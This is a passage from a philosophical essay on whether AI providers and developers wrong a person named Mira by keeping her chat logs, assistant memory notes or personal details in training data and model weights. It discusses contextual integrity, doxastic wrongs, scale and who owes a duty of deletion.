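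So a provider that legitimately has Mira's log might still wrong her by using it to infer a diagnosis she never mentioned. Just storing the log would not wrong her in this way, because the log contains only evidence for the diagnosis.

### When keeping becomes wrong

Even if Mainz is right about inference, his reasoning doesn't justify keeping data forever. Keeping data after the person has asked for its deletion needs its own justification. Mainz says that when people withdraw their consent from a company such as Google, we normally take this to mean that the company should make no more inferences about them, not that its earlier inferences violated their rights. Similarly, Mira's request can make it wrong for the provider to keep her log from then on, without making it wrong to have kept it until then.

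The holder of personal data can sometimes refuse a request to delete it. A bank can keep its record of a debt, and a hospital can keep a record of an operation in case something goes wrong later. European law makes similar exceptions to the right to erasure. The holder needs a reason that would make sense to the person who asked, such as investigating a threat made in the conversation, and not just that deletion is inconvenient.

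The fox-watcher knows what is on his film, whereas the developer in the weights version doesn't know that it has Mira's number. This ignorance excuses the developer somewhat, but less than it would excuse the fox-watcher if he had never checked his camera, because a developer that trains on much of the web knows it has collected many private details, even if it can't say whose. The developer is more like a man who sets up ten thousand cameras along a street and knows that some of them must be pointing at bedrooms.

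### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum would look for the wrong earlier, when the developer took the post from the forum. Her theory, contextual integrity, judges each flow of information by the norms of its social setting. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise it, those norms depend on:

- the type of information
- the roles of the person it describes, the sender and the recipient
- the principles under which the sender passes it on

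*Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) illustrates the theory with a person who discloses their HIV status on a dating app. The person may be happy for other users to know, but this doesn't permit the app to share it with employers or insurers, even if anyone can join the app.

Mira wrote about her health for other patients, so that they could help one another. The developer, a company, copied her post into a training set to build a commercial product. Neither the new recipient nor the new purpose fits the norms of a patients' forum. On this view, the developer may have wronged Mira when it scraped the forum, whether or not the weights retained anything, and it doesn't matter much that strangers could already read the post.

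Rumbold and Wilson describe a real case that resembles hers. In 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app called Radar that alerted users when someone they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress. Samaritans didn't tell the people Radar monitored or ask for their consent. It said that "user privacy is not an issue" because the tweets were public. Many people were furious, and the charity shut Radar down nine days after the launch.

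Everyone who received an alert could already have read the tweet, so Radar revealed nothing secret. But software was now searching people's remarks for signs of illness and drawing attention to them. Rumbold and Wilson think that Samaritans misunderstood what people do when they tweet, and wrongly concluded that the usual norms no longer applied. A developer that treats a patients' forum as free material may be making the same mistake. Mira's complaint is weaker than the Twitter users', though, because Radar drew followers' attention to a particular user's distress, whereas nobody receives an alert about her.

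The theory also has trouble with new practices. In 2010 there was no settled norm about whether a company could train a language model on forum posts. If everyone now expects scraping, it might seem to have become acceptable simply because so many companies did it. A defender can answer that the norms of a patients' forum exist to let ill people speak frankly, and that scraping works against this purpose if it makes them more guarded. This is plausible, but it means that whether scraping wrongs patients depends partly on how they react to it.

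Contextual integrity applies less readily to data that stays where it is. In the log version, Mira sent her messages to the provider and the provider still has them, so there has been no new flow. Under the theory, overlong storage can be a wrong only if the terms on which she sent the messages included a limit, such as "until I delete this". Most people who press a delete button probably assume such a limit.

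### Beliefs that wrong

Some philosophers think one person can wrong another just by believing something about them. If so, perhaps a company can also wrong someone just by storing data about them.

Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder give the best-known example. A man with a drinking problem has been sober for months. At a party he drinks nothing, but a colleague spills wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it when he comes home and concludes that he is drinking again. Even if she never mentions it, he would be hurt to learn what she thought, and he might expect an apology for the belief itself. Basu's *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2021) explains such wrongs by the central role that beliefs play in people's relationships.

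In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means having to do with belief), Enoch and Spectre distinguish modest and ambitious versions of the claim. On the modest version, which Basu and Schroeder defend, a belief that wrongs someone is always also unjustified. The wife needs unusually strong evidence because so much is at stake in the marriage, and a smell of wine isn't enough. On the ambitious version, which Basu defends in other work, a belief can wrong someone even if the evidence supports it.

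The modest version doesn't help Mira, because the evidence that she is ill is her own account, which should be strong enough for anyone.

Munch argues that if certain controversial claims about knowledge are true, privacy rights could bear directly on what people ought to believe. People could then have a duty not to hold a belief at all, whereas most writers accept at most an indirect duty, such as looking away so as not to learn something. Mainz sides with Thomson, who wrote that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". On their view, the violation has to lie in how the other person found out.

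Enoch and Spectre reject both versions of the claim about belief. They imagine that the wife doesn't quite believe her husband is drinking, but her confidence that he is rises from 10% to 80%. He would be hurt in much the same way, yet her new confidence may be what the evidence supports, so the modest version can't explain his complaint. The ambitious version can, but it requires people to think in a way that barely makes sense. A loyal friend would have to tell himself, "The evidence shows that he behaved shamefully, but I believe he didn't, because he's my friend."

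Enoch and Spectre add that the ambitious version of the theory could imply that people should not believe it. If accepting the theory had bad political effects, as the philosopher Jennifer Saul has warned, those effects would be a moral reason to reject it, even if it were true. They conclude that beliefs wrong people only through something else, such as a failure to hear someone out before judging them.

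This last suggestion seems right and fits Mira's case well. If an engineer learns of her illness while fixing a bug, she can reasonably demand that he stop reading and tell nobody, but it would be odd for her to demand that he stop believing she is ill.

### Whether a model has anything like a belief

The objection about confidence doesn't show that the developer wronged Mira when training made her number 10,000 times more probable. Even if raising one's confidence can wrong someone, the probability that certain digits come next isn't confidence that they are her phone number. A model can rate "cat" a likely continuation of "The dog barked at the" without believing that any dog barked at any cat. The model also gives Mira's number a probability of only one in a million, similar to that of many wrong numbers, and nobody would believe that all of those numbers were hers.

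A note in an assistant's memory is more like a belief, at least for philosophers who don't think belief requires conscious understanding, because the assistant treats the note as true and acts on it in many different tasks. But when Mira told the assistant she was ill, she wanted it to believe her, and it took her at her word. She therefore doesn't share the husband's complaint that his wife didn't trust him.

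The idea fits better when a system misjudges its user. Holmov and colleagues found that language models estimate whether a user's intent is hostile, and that this estimate affects whether they refuse a request. If a nurse asks about fatal doses and the model wrongly estimates that she means to poison someone, she has something like the husband's grievance. But she would object to the unfair estimate, and deleting her data wouldn't answer that objection and might make the next estimate worse.

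### A billion people at once

A developer might reply that it didn't single Mira out. Her post was one of billions of documents, nobody chose it, and the company had no interest in her. On this view, scraping the web is more like photographing a crowd that happens to include her than like reading her diary.

The number of people doesn't by itself weaken her claim. Markovich and colleagues use an old idea from legal theory, that a right against everybody is a set of separate rights against particular people. The owner of a field has one claim that you stay off it and a separate, identical claim against every other person. Likewise, a developer that owes something to each of a billion people has a billion duties, rather than one weak duty spread among them. A man who napped in every bed in town without permission would wrong everyone whose bed he used, even if he had no interest in any particular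 person's bed.

Still, it matters whether someone is singled out. A secret police file is an insult partly because an official thought its subject worth watching, and a training set contains no such judgement about Mira. People in an ordinary crowd photograph also have little reason to complain, mainly because it shows only what passers-by could see anyway. If someone photographed a full waiting room at a clinic for a catalogue of chairs, every patient could object even though he singled none of them out. The developer's lack of interest in Mira makes its conduct less insulting, but it doesn't give the developer permission to hold her data.

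Scale can also make a duty impractical to fulfil. No company could ask a billion people for consent one by one, which is a fair excuse for not asking. But scale is a weak excuse for leaving phone numbers in the training data, since a simple filter can remove most of them.

### Why people may remember

If Mira talks about her illness on a bus, the passenger behind her might remember it for years. Nobody thinks he wrongs her by remembering. If people may hold information about one another in their heads, it might seem that companies may hold it on their servers.

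But people can't forget things on purpose. Rumbold and Wilson discuss neighbours who quarrel so loudly that you can't help overhearing them. The neighbours haven't waived their right to privacy, but they have made it impossible for you to fulfil part of your duty, so that part lapses. You still shouldn't listen closely or repeat what you hear. The passenger is in the same position. His memory is blameless because he can't choose to forget, whereas a provider can delete a log or a note with a few commands.

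The developer in the weights version made its own duty impossible by training on Mira's post, whereas the neighbours made yours impossible by shouting. So the developer can't excuse itself as the passenger can, even though nobody yet has a reliable way to make a large model forget one post. Someone who borrows money and spends it still owes it, even if he can't repay.

A second reason for leaving people's memories alone is probably that a duty to forget would give others a claim over someone's mind, and his memories of Mira are also part of his own life. Even if people learned to forget at will, it might be wrong to demand it of them. That would be no reason to let a company keep its logs, because a company has no such life to protect.

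### Who owes the duty, and what would discharge it

In the memory and log versions, the provider would owe Mira the duty, since it decides what to keep and can delete it. In the weights version, the developer would owe it, because it chose the training data. People who download the weights are more like the innocent buyer of the stolen photographs. They owe her nothing until they learn what they have, and then they owe her whatever they can reasonably do. In practice Mira could never find them all, so the developer has a reason to take more care before it publishes anything.

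Giving notice wouldn't fulfill the duty. If the man in your bed had left a note explaining what he had done, he would still have had no right to be there. But notice matters because Mira can't object to something she has never heard of. A developer that can't say whose details its model retains could at least publish which forums it trained on, so that people who posted there could ask about their own details. If Mira asked, the developer could test the model with her post and see whether her number came out.

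Payment wouldn't discharge it either, unless she agreed to the price. The intruder who takes a nap still wrongs the homeowner if he leaves money on the bedside table. Some people have proposed giving everyone property rights in their personal data, so that they could sell it and share in the profits. The philosopher Francis Cheneval defends this idea by arguing from John Locke's theory of property that people own the information about themselves. Mainz disputes that argument in a doctoral thesis. Even if people did own the information, a sale would require their agreement. Without it, payment is compensation for a wrong the developer has already committed.

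Mira's consent would release the developer from this duty if she understood what she was agreeing to and could change her mind. If she learned about the model later and decided she didn't mind, the developer would no longer wrong her by keeping her number, although she could still complain that it hadn't asked first. Only Mira can give this consent, so the sister who told an assistant about her illness can't give it for her.

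Deleting Mira's number can't undo the fact that it was taken, but it ends the keeping, and deletion is usually all she could want in the memory and log versions. If the developer can't reliably remove the number from the weights, it still owes her the closest substitute it can manage, such as blocking the number for now, deleting her post from the training data and leaving it out of the next model. The developer should also delete the old model when it retires it.
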